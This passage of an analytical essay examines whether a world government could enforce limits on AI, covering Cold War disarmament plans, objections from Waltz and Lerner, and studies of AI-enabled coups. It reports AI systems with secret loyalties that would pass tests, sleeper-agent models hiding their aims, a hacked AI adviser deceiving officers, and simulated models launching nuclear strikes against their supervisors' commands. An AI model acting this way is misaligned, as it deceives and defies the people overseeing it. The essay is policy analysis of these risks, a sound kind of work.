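The host government might still protect the data centre, perhaps because it had ordered the training run itself. American history shows two ways such a standoff could end. In 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used his state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. President Dwight Eisenhower later took command of the Guard and sent in about a thousand paratroopers, and the students went to school. In 1860, as South Carolina prepared to secede, the federal judge, prosecutor and marshal there resigned. President James Buchanan told Congress that he could not enforce federal law in the state without them. At least 600,000 people died in the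 civil war that followed. Hamilton had admitted that no form of government could always prevent a rebellion on that scale.

Eisenhower had a much stronger army than Faubus, and the Arkansas guardsmen obeyed him over their governor. A world government would need both advantages to raid a laboratory that the American or Chinese government was determined to defend. Wendt's world state would rely on national armies, so it would depend heavily on their officers obeying a world court against their own country.

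Without such officers, laws that apply to individuals achieve much less. The International Criminal Court can charge anyone, including a head of state, but it has no police. In 2023 it issued a warrant for Russian President Vladimir Putin. Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest him when he visited in September 2024.

### Two American proposals for a world monopoly

The United States has twice formally proposed putting the most dangerous weapons, or all serious military power, under a world authority. Bernard Baruch presented the first proposal, the Baruch Plan, to a UN commission in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, license the harmless ones and inspect any country. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent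 member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it.

In a secret memorandum of November 1945, which Musto describes, British Prime Minister Clement Attlee had already warned his cabinet that a great power could use the veto to protect a small aggressor or itself, and that nobody could then lawfully authorise the use of the bomb. Baruch's rule would have removed this legal obstacle, but it would not have given the Council an army capable of punishing the Soviet Union. Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat who had led work on an earlier version of the plan, thought the language about punishment added nothing to the treaty and would probably prevent Soviet agreement.

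Acheson's version had relied on early warning instead. The authority would own the dangerous plants and spread them among countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its intentions, and the others would have perhaps a year to respond before it had a bomb. An AI authority could own large data centres in the same way. But the warning might be much shorter, because a government that seized a working data centre could start training a model almost at once.

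The Soviet Union proposed instead to ban atomic weapons first, destroy existing ones within three months, and keep the veto. Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Under Baruch's timetable, Soviet leaders would have had to open their country to inspectors and stop work on a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go further without Soviet consent.

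Better drafting might not have saved the plan. According to *Arms Control and Disarmament*, Stalin would not accept any agreement that stopped him from acquiring nuclear weapons independently. A government can also easily propose a world authority when it expects its rival to refuse. The same account finds "a large element of hypocrisy" in how the Americans presented their offer, since they were certain the other side could not accept it.

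The second proposal, President John F. Kennedy's September 1961 plan for general disarmament in three stages, went much further. By the last stage, countries would keep only the forces they needed for order at home, and a UN peace force would grow until no state had the military power to challenge it. This would have given the UN the central power of a world government, although Kennedy did not call it one.

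The plan left open whether the peace force would have nuclear weapons. An early draft called for destroying every state's weapons of mass destruction, but Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, had that passage deleted because the force might need some. His colleagues agreed to leave the matter to negotiation. At talks in Geneva in 1962, the American delegate Arthur Dean said that a force without nuclear weapons would keep the mice in their cages while the lions roamed freely. He asked what the world would do if, after general disarmament, some irresponsible group turned out to have kept a bomb.

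In talks in the summer of 1961, before Kennedy presented the plan, Soviet officials objected that nobody could guarantee such a force would serve peace rather than one group of states. They pointed to the UN troops in the Congo, whom they blamed for the overthrow and killing of its prime minister, Patrice Lumumba. The *Cincinnati Enquirer* also feared that the other side would control the force, and could foresee it attacking the United States. The *Chicago Tribune* called world government the most serious threat the country had ever faced. Musto concludes that Soviet and domestic opposition led the Kennedy administration to let the idea of a nuclear-armed force fade, and that the disarmament plan behind it was improbable anyway.

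Some early readers of *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), an article from a study for the US disarmament agency, suggested a milder version in which countries would keep their military factories but use them only as agents of the world authority. The published article rejects this version as not really different. If no state was to be able to challenge the force, no state could be able to withhold its supplies either. In 1958 the British defence minister, Duncan Sandys, had secretly suggested that a world authority might make its small nuclear weapons in its own factories. An AI authority would face the same problem with chips. If its inspectors and soldiers relied on AI running in American data centres, the United States could disable them by cutting off the service.

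### Schelling on a large country that refuses

The American economist and strategist Thomas Schelling asked how a world force would fight. In a 1962 essay on disarmament, he wrote that only "universal brain surgery" could make people forget how to build weapons. A disarmed country would still have factories and engineers, so a crisis could become a race to rearm, and the country that rearmed first might win the war. Somebody would still have to deter countries from starting that race. This applies even more strongly to AI, because anyone who knows the methods can use them again once they have enough chips.

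Schelling's *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) considers how such a force would deal with the large industrial countries that had once had nuclear weapons. He did not expect anyone to find an ideal strategy, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had trouble finding strategies for themselves. But the force would need a strategy unless it was purely ceremonial, and it would have to decide in advance what to do if a great power started to rearm. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* takes up Schelling's point that choosing this strategy would become a central concern of world politics.

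The obvious options all have serious problems. The force could threaten to destroy cities, but a great power might not believe that a world authority would kill millions of people over one illegal factory. It could invade and occupy the country, but that would take an army large enough to frighten everyone else too. A blockade would be slow to hurt a country with plenty of food and fuel. A threat to attack only the illegal factory would be more believable, but the country could rebuild it in secret and shut out inspectors, as Iran has shut them out of its bombed sites since June 2025.

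Schelling suggested basing the force inside the larger industrial countries. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, who drew up a plan for world law, wanted its main bases on easily defended islands and peninsulas, and Sohn's list included Malta, Iceland and Zanzibar. Troops in Malta would be safe from seizure but far from any factory they had to shut down. Basing them outside Chicago or Shanghai would put them within hours of the factory, but the host country could surround them. An AI authority would have to make the same choice about its officers. Officers who lived at the data centres and controlled the power supply could stop a training run at once, unless the local army seized them first.

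The force would also find it hard to prepare. Schelling noted that NATO could not openly plan for some contingencies because they were too politically sensitive. A world headquarters would be planning invasions of the United States and China with American and Chinese officers on its staff. Without those plans, it would have no strategy for its two most dangerous opponents.

A world government would have less of an advantage over its most powerful members than an ordinary government has over its suspects. Police can usually overpower a suspect because even a very large company is small compared with the state. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and China about a sixth, and abolishing their sovereignty on paper would not change that. A world government could treat a start-up in either country as a criminal suspect, but if the American or Chinese government refused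 to obey, the world government would have to use deterrence, and the risk of war would return.

### Weak law and civil war

Kant's warning that law weakens as a government's range grows made good sense in 1795, when an order could take months to cross the world. Today the governments of China and India each rule more people than were alive then, and can send an order anywhere in their territory in seconds. So large populations and long distances no longer rule out effective law. But local officials still have to carry out the order, and a world government would inherit many countries where police are corrupt or courts barely function. An illegal developer could choose among these countries, so limits on AI would be about as strong as enforcement in the worst-governed place with enough electricity for a data centre.

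The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that the prospect of world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". He thought a central authority over peoples with little in common would struggle to get the resources it needed to hold them together, and that the more power it gained, the more reason each state would have to fight for control of it. Waltz also pointed out that the most destructive wars in the century after Napoleon's defeat took place inside states. The Taiping Rebellion in China may have killed 20 million people.

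Recent conflict data partly support him. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, recorded 61 armed conflicts in 2024, the most in any year since 1946, when its data begin. It counts a conflict between governments, or between a government and an organised group, if it kills at least 25 people in battle in a year. Fewer than one in ten of the 2024 conflicts were between states. That count predates the 2025 fighting between Israel and Iran, India and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia. Even so, most armed conflicts still take place inside a state that already has a government, and a world government would not remove their causes.

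Wars between states make up a larger share of deaths than of conflicts. About 129,000 people died in battle in these conflicts in 2024, about 76,000 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. A world government that had prevented only that war would have prevented more than half of those deaths. A nuclear war between states could kill far more people than any of the year's civil wars, so the number of conflicts understates what a world government might gain by preventing wars between great powers.

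The 61 conflicts took place in only 36 countries. In most countries, including large ones such as China and the United States, no armed group was fighting the government on this scale. A monopoly on violence usually keeps the peace where it is well established, and civil wars tend to happen where the government's claim to one has failed. A world government would inherit all of those wars on its first day, and if Russia and Ukraine went on fighting, their war would count as a civil war too. The figures therefore support Waltz's warning that unity is not the same as peace. They do not establish that a world government would cause a civil war, because they do not show whether most of its subjects would accept it.

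Supporters of world government also take this danger seriously. *What Could Go Wrong?* (Bess 2022), a chapter of a book that envisages a global federal government in the twenty-second century, describes several ways such a government might fail. Severe climate change might lead people to retreat into national or regional enclaves. The global legislature could deadlock, as the UN did during the Cold War. Or one nation or group of nations might take control of the government, which would lead to either an Orwellian superstate or a global civil war.

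Deadlock would be a particular problem for limits on AI because they go out of date quickly. If algorithms improve at the rate assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, developers could get around its thresholds in a little over four years. If a legislature took five years to agree on new thresholds, its police would be left enforcing limits that no longer restricted developers much.

### Lerner's objections

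In *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018), the law professor Craig Lerner wrote the longest list of objections. Most are about "global governance", a loose term for international rules and institutions that may fall well short of a government. He argues that countries will not agree on how to handle the dangers of AI because some have much more to gain from the technology than others. He also thought AI experiments were so cheap that individuals and small groups could run them unnoticed. They can no longer train a frontier model that cheaply or discreetly, but they can still run a stolen or published one.

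Even a global institution that everyone accepted might make bad judgments. Lerner fears groupthink, in which people adopt the view they believe their colleagues hold. Analysts tend to be rewarded for telling their superiors what they want to hear, and those who disagree may have left by the time they are proved right. He cites a CIA analyst who described the Soviet Union's deep problems in 1983 and was in a tiny minority. With AI, a single licensing authority might approve a dangerous model because all its experts had trained in the same methods and shared the same mistaken theory. If there were several independent regulators, one might object, but its objection would not protect people in its own country if another country went ahead.

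Lerner also sees value in different countries trying different rules and learning from one another, and in separate teams working on the same problem, because they may find an answer that one large team would miss. He calculates that if ten independent teams each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent.

For dangerous AI, the same arithmetic counts against his argument. If ten independent projects each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would also be 65 per cent. Having many independent groups helps when one success is enough, as in the search for a vaccine or a way to make AI safe, but it is dangerous when a single failure could be catastrophic. A world government could try to keep the benefit and limit the danger by letting many laboratories work on safety while permitting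 very few to train the most powerful models.

A world government could also use several inspectorates. If three each had a 70 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre, and their failures were independent, about 3 per cent of such sites would escape all three. Lerner warns that such independence is hard to achieve. The space shuttle Challenger had several seals on its rocket boosters, but all were vulnerable to the same freezing temperatures. Similarly, if three inspectorates relied on the same AI model to read their satellite images, they might all miss the same sites.

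Lerner also objects that voters can remove a national government, but it is unclear who could remove a global elite, and technology might help that elite become a tyranny. He thinks accountable national governments also act more decisively, and his main example is the Manhattan Project, the largely American effort to build the atomic bomb. The project shows that a state can build something quickly, but it is a poor example for deciding who should restrain a dangerous technology. Fear of a German bomb drove the Americans to build their own, and a world government would be meant to prevent that kind of race.

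### The first AGI project as a world government

Wendt expects a world state to take one or two centuries, and Bess imagines a global government in 2150. *AGI and World Government*, published as work in progress in January 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, describes a route that could take a few years, without a treaty or a vote. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a very wide range of mental work at least as well as skilled people. Forethought argues that the first project to build it could become a world government in practice, even if nobody intended this.

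The argument assumes that the project can make its AI follow instructions reliably. If it cannot, the likely danger is an AI that rules for itself. If it can, the developers must decide whose instructions the AI will follow when its written principles are unclear or need changing. The project's governing board would most likely have the final say, and would then control all the later systems that the AI helped to build.

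The AI might then speed up AI research enough to produce superintelligence quickly, in what Forethought calls an intelligence explosion. Unless others acted in time, the project could become strong enough to dominate the world. It might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The board could still choose to share its power, for example by publishing the model or handing it to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

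Whether the project gained this much power would depend on how fast AI progressed, how long that progress lasted and how far the project could continue without outside help. Forethought says nobody currently knows the answers, but thinks the evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is extreme in all three respects.

The case for speed is the most developed. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. The paper argues that once AI can replace human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen in under a decade.

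At ten times the normal pace, a project that was six months ahead of its closest rival would have a lead worth five years of ordinary progress. Such a lead might be decisive or might matter very little. The United States had no atomic bomb in 1940 and used two in 1945, but an army with the equipment of 1985 could have given one with the equipment of 1990 a hard fight. For a lead worth fifty years, the project would have to be five years ahead, or keep its six-month lead while progress ran at a hundred times the normal pace. So if progress is only ten times as fast as normal, the first project also needs a long head start to be sure of a decisive lead.

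Physical work could also slow the project down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. A superintelligence might design a robot soldier in an afternoon, but the project would still need mines and factories to make a million. And as long as a rival could launch missiles from nuclear submarines hidden at sea, the project would control only one very powerful state among others.

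Dependence on outside suppliers is another weakness. The most advanced chips come mainly from a Taiwanese company, TSMC, which buys essential machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. If either country cut off supplies, the project could keep using the chips it already had but would struggle to add more. This would be a strong threat against a project that needed years of growth, but not against one that needed only a few months.

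How easily a project could be stopped would also depend on who owns it. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to rule the world, because its own government can watch it and take it over. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026, which took two models offline within a day, supports this. No higher authority could do the same to a government project, although other countries could threaten war or cut off chip supplies to get access to its model. A group of governments would be harder to stop because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful countries outside. Forethought would therefore prefer a coalition of democracies, with temporary rules and fixed voting shares, to a single country.

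The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not become a world government. It had few bombs at first, its people wanted their soldiers home, and its leaders did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. So a state with a decisive weapon may be unwilling or unable to rule everyone else. This precedent is less reassuring about AGI, because a superintelligence might also supply the soldiers, administrators and police that an occupation requires.

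### Why outsiders might attack first

Stalin ended the American nuclear monopoly by building his own bomb, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, rather than by attacking the United States. Forethought expects countries outside an AGI project to consider similar measures, such as stealing the model's weights or taking shortcuts on safety to catch up. It also thinks the prospect of a world government makes these countries more likely to launch military strikes.

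Rival governments would have a strong reason to strike early. Suppose one believes that an attack now has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, and an attack a year later only 20 per cent. The evidence that the project will succeed may be much better in a year, but by waiting the government would lose most of its chance to stop it. It might therefore attack a project that was never going to give anyone control of the world. Waltz's warning about the prospect of world government fits this case closely, since the war would start before the new government existed.

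Zweibelson (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for military planners in *The Singleton Paradox*. He argues that an AI singleton might free humanity from war or set off a catastrophic war between those who already had one and those still trying to build one. In the second case, the leader might be the one to attack, because it would want to stop its rivals before they caught up, and the rivals would know it had this motive.

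Forethought's remedy is to promise outsiders a large share of the benefits and give them credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Sharing the benefits could help a good deal, because a government that expected AI to make its people rich would have more to lose from a war. The assurances are harder to provide. If the project succeeds and becomes as powerful as Forethought fears, other countries will no longer be able to punish it for breaking its word. Hobbes saw this weakness in every agreement without a common power to enforce it, and in this case that power would be the party that made the promise.

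The project could make the promise more believable by giving outsiders some control in advance, such as a veto over military uses or custody of equipment the project could not replace. But Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the project, because they might use it to make the resulting government authoritarian. China and Russia would then remain outside the project with only the promise, and both have nuclear weapons and the means to attack a data centre.

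## Keeping control of the enforcers when force is automated

A government's threats depend on the people who carry them out, and those people can refuse. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to break down the doors and drag the members out, and that he had not carried out the order. The members voted 190 to none to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, and its ruling gave part of the credit for the end of martial law to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

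Armed robots that obeyed the president could have cleared the building. Any national or global authority that enforces limits on AI will probably want such robots, because they are cheap and don't get tired. If it has them, somebody still needs to be able to stop the person giving the orders.

### Why rulers have needed willing enforcers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a state's police, intelligence services and armed forces tie the government to the people it rules. The government cannot treat its enforcers too badly, or do too much harm to the communities they come from, because the enforcers could overthrow it or stand aside while someone else did. Enforcers can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations, and even totalitarian states have had to staff their secret police with people.

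States have also needed their subjects as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a practical reason to educate them and sometimes to extend their political rights. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with states that live mainly on oil revenue, which need taxpayers less and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Citizens of these states take less part in politics.

The more people a ruler has to persuade, the less likely they are all to obey. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is only about 11 per cent. If copies of one AI model run all ten units, they will probably all make the same choice, and the chance rises to about 80 per cent. Real officers do influence one another, and successful plotters often make their victory look inevitable, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*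 (2025) points out, but ten officers are still much harder to win over than one.

Refusal by human enforcers often fails too. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. The leadership replaced him, and the army went in anyway. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and most of the plotters found enough people to obey them. So the fair comparison is between AI enforcers and human ones who sometimes obey the wrong person.

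### What changes when AI does the work

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could make the security apparatus much stronger while removing the people who might restrain it. Surveillance would cover more people more accurately, and autonomous units could do the work of soldiers. A government might also be able to predict a protest and stop it before it grew large, which would weaken the threat of revolution that has made even autocrats cautious.

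This could happen without anyone planning to seize power. Governments would adopt AI to keep up with other states, to run their offices more cheaply, and to replace officials who might take bribes, build their own power base or object on principle. Each step might improve services or reduce crime. Elections could continue while citizens gradually lost the means to force the government to respond to them. This argument is theoretical, and the oil states are its closest real precedent.

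The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) makes a similar argument about the economy in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. Owners and rulers have always needed other people's labour, and AI combined with capable robots could end that need. He calls this scenario a "tail risk", meaning it is unlikely but would be terrible. He thinks the debate about whether humans can control AI has neglected the question of "who controls those who control the AI".

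A well-trained AI enforcer could refuse unlawful orders more reliably than a person, because it would have no job or pension to lose. That would require somebody to define an unlawful order and train the model to recognise one, and whoever could retrain the model could remove the refusal.

A machine might also disobey when it should obey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which Xu and colleagues put 12 AI models in simulated crises. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. The models are now old and the crises weren't real, but the result shows why letting AI refuse orders is an incomplete answer. An overseer needs a machine that will refuse an order to arrest the legislature but obey an order to stop shooting.

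### Who could stage an AI-enabled coup

Forethought's April 2025 study of coups considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. It reported that many researchers and industry leaders thought this plausible within five or ten years. It argues that the people most likely to use such AI to seize power are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Established democracies would not be safe, because their protection has come largely from soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

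The first of the study's three risk factors is AI that is openly loyal to one leader, which could come about without a plot. Suppose that, during a crisis, an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. The robots might then obey an illegal order from the head of state.

The second danger is secret loyalty. An AI system could appear to serve the army while really serving the head of the company that built it. Once AI does most AI development, one compromised generation could pass its loyalty to the next, and few humans would be able to notice. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. According to the study, the deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025.

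The third factor is exclusive access, meaning that a few people can use much more powerful AI than everyone else. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading projects, and a government might merge them for security. Inside a project, executives could keep the best model to themselves once they no longer needed human researchers.

These factors make it possible to seize power in several ways. A leader could order an automated force to act, or someone it secretly obeys could take control of it. Someone with far better hacking tools could take over other people's machines, and a company with automated factories could build its own force. AI could also assist an ordinary coup, or help an elected leader dismantle the courts and legislature step by step. The army need not be fully automated, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed out.

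The first two factors depend on governments and armies relying heavily on AI. Exclusive access does not, and one forum post, *The Coup That Arrived Early*, argues that it already exists. Its example is Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations a powerful hacking model that it kept from the public. Access was restricted, but sharing a model with a group of outside organisations is much less dangerous than reserving it for a single user. Forethought itself recommends giving hacking abilities first to those who protect critical systems, because releasing them publicly would help criminals. The danger would be greater if the group shrank, or if its members could not see what the developer did with the same model.

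### Safeguards, and what a world government would do to them

Forethought's proposed safeguards begin with rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a developer's security or build a secret loyalty into an AI. No one should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Either many officers should each control a small group of machines, or a large group of machines should act only when several people approve, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

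The number of machines each officer controls matters as much as the number of officers. If ten officers each controlled enough machines to take the capital, there would be ten possible plotters instead of one.

Technical checks would enforce the rules. Developers would keep logs of how people used their models, have several people review the code, and divide the work between separate teams. They would also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone could later check whether somebody had altered the model. Independent groups would test the models before the army used them.

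Testing is much better at catching careless design than secret loyalty. An AI that obeyed 1 per cent of unlawful orders would pass 100 random tests about 37 per cent of the time, and 300 tests only about 5 per cent. A secretly loyal AI could pass any number of tests, because it would misbehave only for its master. This is why Forethought wants auditors to see the training data, the code and the model's internals as well as its answers.

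Finally, the study recommends spreading knowledge and power. Auditors, many employees and legislators from all major parties should know what the leading models can do, and several independent AI projects should supply the armed forces. Buying robots from three manufacturers would do little to spread power if all three used the same company's AI.

A ruler could remove many of these protections. Forethought admits this but thinks the protections would still help, because many people who might seize power would do so only if an easy opportunity arose. This seems plausible for an ambitious general, but much less so for someone who has spent years preparing.

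A model that refuses to fire on protesters also conflicts with what armies want. It has much in common with the altered Claude that Judge Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear. A general may call a refusal sabotage even if a legislature considers it a safeguard, so a law would have to settle in advance which refusals the army must accept.

Forethought designed its safeguards mainly for democratic states, and some would work very differently under a world government. One tentative proposal would ban autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, leaving any human rebellion to the human army. Everyone would be a citizen of a world government, so this rule would forbid it to use autonomous weapons against anyone. Soldiers everywhere could then still refuse orders to put down a rebellion. But the government would need a human army large enough to deal with a rebellious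 great power, and it would be strongly tempted to make an exception.

Oversight by allied countries would disappear, since no country would be outside the government. Competing suppliers could survive only if the government allowed them. If it limited AI by permitting only one frontier project, nobody else would have the expertise to audit that project, and the AI systems doing the project's own audits might be secretly loyal. Forethought makes this point about a single national project, but acknowledges that merging projects could also reduce racing and make theft harder. A world authority could license two or three projects with separate staff to check one another, but thieves would then have more places from which to steal a model.

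Another proposal is to let humans shut down autonomous weapons remotely, using a switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. The switch could stop a coup, but a plotter who captured it could disable the units that would have resisted. Its holders would therefore need the same kind of supervision as the weapons' commanders.

### Capture in a divided world and capture of the world

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives one of the main reasons for wanting a global authority, but he also warns that global governance could create a "world order with single point of failure". If a sufficiently harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, he writes, "it could be game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative that might be better.

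Bostrom also mentions slower failures. A world government would be further from ordinary people than national governments are, so it might become rigid or drift away from the public interest without any coup. The tools it built for emergencies would also remain available to its successors. He quotes a warning that cameras installed in homes, even if used lawfully for many years, would be hard to dismantle and dangerous if the wrong people took over.

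In a world of many states, someone who captures a government still faces other states' armies, and opponents can organise abroad. Someone who captured a world government would control everything, so plotters would have a much stronger motive and nobody outside could resist them. This would also affect how long the regime could last.

But a divided world limits the loss only if its states are fairly evenly matched. Forethought warns that if one country gains an overwhelming lead in AI, whoever seizes power there could go on to control the rest of the world. In that case, outsiders would have almost as much at stake in that country's internal safeguards as its citizens do, without being able to vote on them.

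### How rivalry can lead to capture

Defenders of a world government can reply that rivalry makes capture more likely in the first place. A state that fears a neighbour's drones will want its own quickly and may deploy them before anyone has checked whom they obey. When many states are in this position, generals, presidents and suppliers have many opportunities to take control.

American policy in 2026 is some evidence for this. The Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI on 9 January (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, telling commanders that military AI would be a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI does what people intend. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless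 Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy treats procedural safeguards as liabilities and measures success by speed of adoption instead of reliability. In June, President Trump directed the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

These documents show that officials give rivalry as a reason to accept alignment risks, but not that anyone has deployed machines capable of a coup. A government that wanted more obedient forces for other reasons could also cite a foreign threat.

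A foreign enemy could also capture the machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyberattack on an automated army can give the attacker control of the weapons, whereas bombing only destroys them. A world government would have no foreign enemies, but rebels and criminals could still try to hack its forces.

A single government would have no rivals, but that removes only one of the three incentives Kulveit and colleagues describe. It would still want cheaper administration and more obedient officials. If it also took on the kind of preventive policing Bostrom considers, it would need AI to watch billions of people.

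A new world government that feared a rebellion by the United States or China would be under much the same pressure to automate its forces as a state with a powerful neighbour. Human soldiers are slower and may dispute orders, so only a government that nobody could challenge could safely keep them as a precaution. The capture of such a government would also do the most harm. The founders of a world government would have to write the requirement for human enforcers into its constitution while some states were still strong enough to insist on it.

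### Signs that control is slipping

Overseers such as legislatures, courts and inspectors need to find out whom the machines obey before any coup. Some warning signs are visible in advance, although none proves that anyone intends to seize power.

One is that a single office begins to control armed systems. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the American military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two officials leading the project report directly to Hegseth and plan for the command to begin operating by October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this type, but they write in their memo that if legislation does not come, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

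The United States has other unified commands, and a single headquarters may just buy drones more efficiently. The line about delegating authority is more worrying than the headquarters, because it suggests that officials might carry out part of the plan without new legislation. Congress could ask how many armed machines would move on one person's order, and which human officers would have to agree first.

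The lack of an independent audit is another sign. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six AI systems that the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia have used for surveillance, policing or war. Centralised systems under executive control, particularly in security and military institutions, often escaped formal oversight. Dividing a system among several bodies did not solve the problem, because each could treat the others as responsible. The study relies on public information about partly secret systems, so it may have missed some internal checks. Still, it gives an overseer good reason to ask which person can stop a system, as well as which bodies review it.

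Hegseth has listed "test and evaluation" among the areas where he wants to remove barriers, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He may have meant faster tests rather than weaker ones. An overseer could find out by checking whether testers can still delay a system and how often they have done so.

Auditing AI is also technically harder than auditing missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a nuclear treaty measured neutrons to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can yet establish whom an AI model will obey. An official who says a system has "passed its audit" should therefore have to say what the auditors could examine.

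Dependence on one supplier is easier to see. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). More than 100,000 people in the department use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Poland is introducing Palantir's software in every branch of its armed forces under a $300 million contract (Udinmwen, 2026, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*). Two armies under separate governments could then share a flaw or a hidden loyalty, so there may be fewer independent checks than there are states.

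There is no evidence that Palantir's software has such a loyalty, and software that analyses data cannot surround a parliament by itself. But in one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack an AI adviser that most officers use and have it tell them all that a coup has already succeeded. Giving officers a second AI adviser from another company would make this deception much harder.

A supplier can also restrain a government, as Anthropic tried to do in its dispute with the Pentagon. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites reports that the military struggled to remove Anthropic's model from important systems after blacklisting the company. This dependence gave Anthropic some power to resist, but it could also give a less scrupulous supplier power over the military. An overseer should therefore ask how long replacing each supplier would take and whether anyone has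 tried it in an exercise.

Human approval can become a formality. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) notes that time pressure and complexity may make oversight of military AI "more formal than meaningful". An officer who has to approve 1,000 proposals in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. An overseer could test for this by measuring how often officers reject proposals and secretly including some that they should reject. If officers approve those too, their approval is no longer working as a check, even if the rules still require it.

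Unclear definitions can hide how much force a government has automated. Tan (2026) says in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Under a narrow enough definition, a ministry could buy machines that choose their own targets and truthfully report that it has no autonomous weapons. Legislators would learn more by asking what each machine can do after its operator stops giving instructions.

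## Removing a coercive regime that AI runs or sustains

If overseers miss the warning signs or fail to act on them, a ruler may end up with armed machines that obey him instead of the law. Someone then has to remove him, or the AI that has taken his place. The fact that past dictatorships ended is reassuring only if whatever ended them would also work against a regime with AI, and against one that governed the whole world.

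### Why totalitarian states have ended

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan distinguishes totalitarian governments, which try to remake their subjects and take over the economy, the media and the armed forces to do it, from authoritarian governments, which mostly want to stay in charge. Authoritarian governments have often lasted a long time, but the main totalitarian ones did not. Caplan thinks their end was largely luck rather than inevitable.

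Nazi Germany lasted 12 years and ended because foreign armies defeated it. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he would have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died. Communist rule was most secure while they were starving millions of people. It loosened when conditions were comparatively good, because their successors did not want to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. Caplan believes the Soviet leadership could have avoided the collapse of 1991 by considering only hardliners for the position it gave Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985.

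He thinks successors softened mainly because free countries existed alongside theirs. People in those countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials, including future leaders, were the most likely to travel and see it. A totalitarian regime can prevent these demoralising comparisons by shutting out the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas. It falls behind and its army weakens until a neighbour can overthrow it at little risk.

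A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better country to visit, and it could stagnate without fear of invasion. Caplan adds that stagnation might even help, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime.

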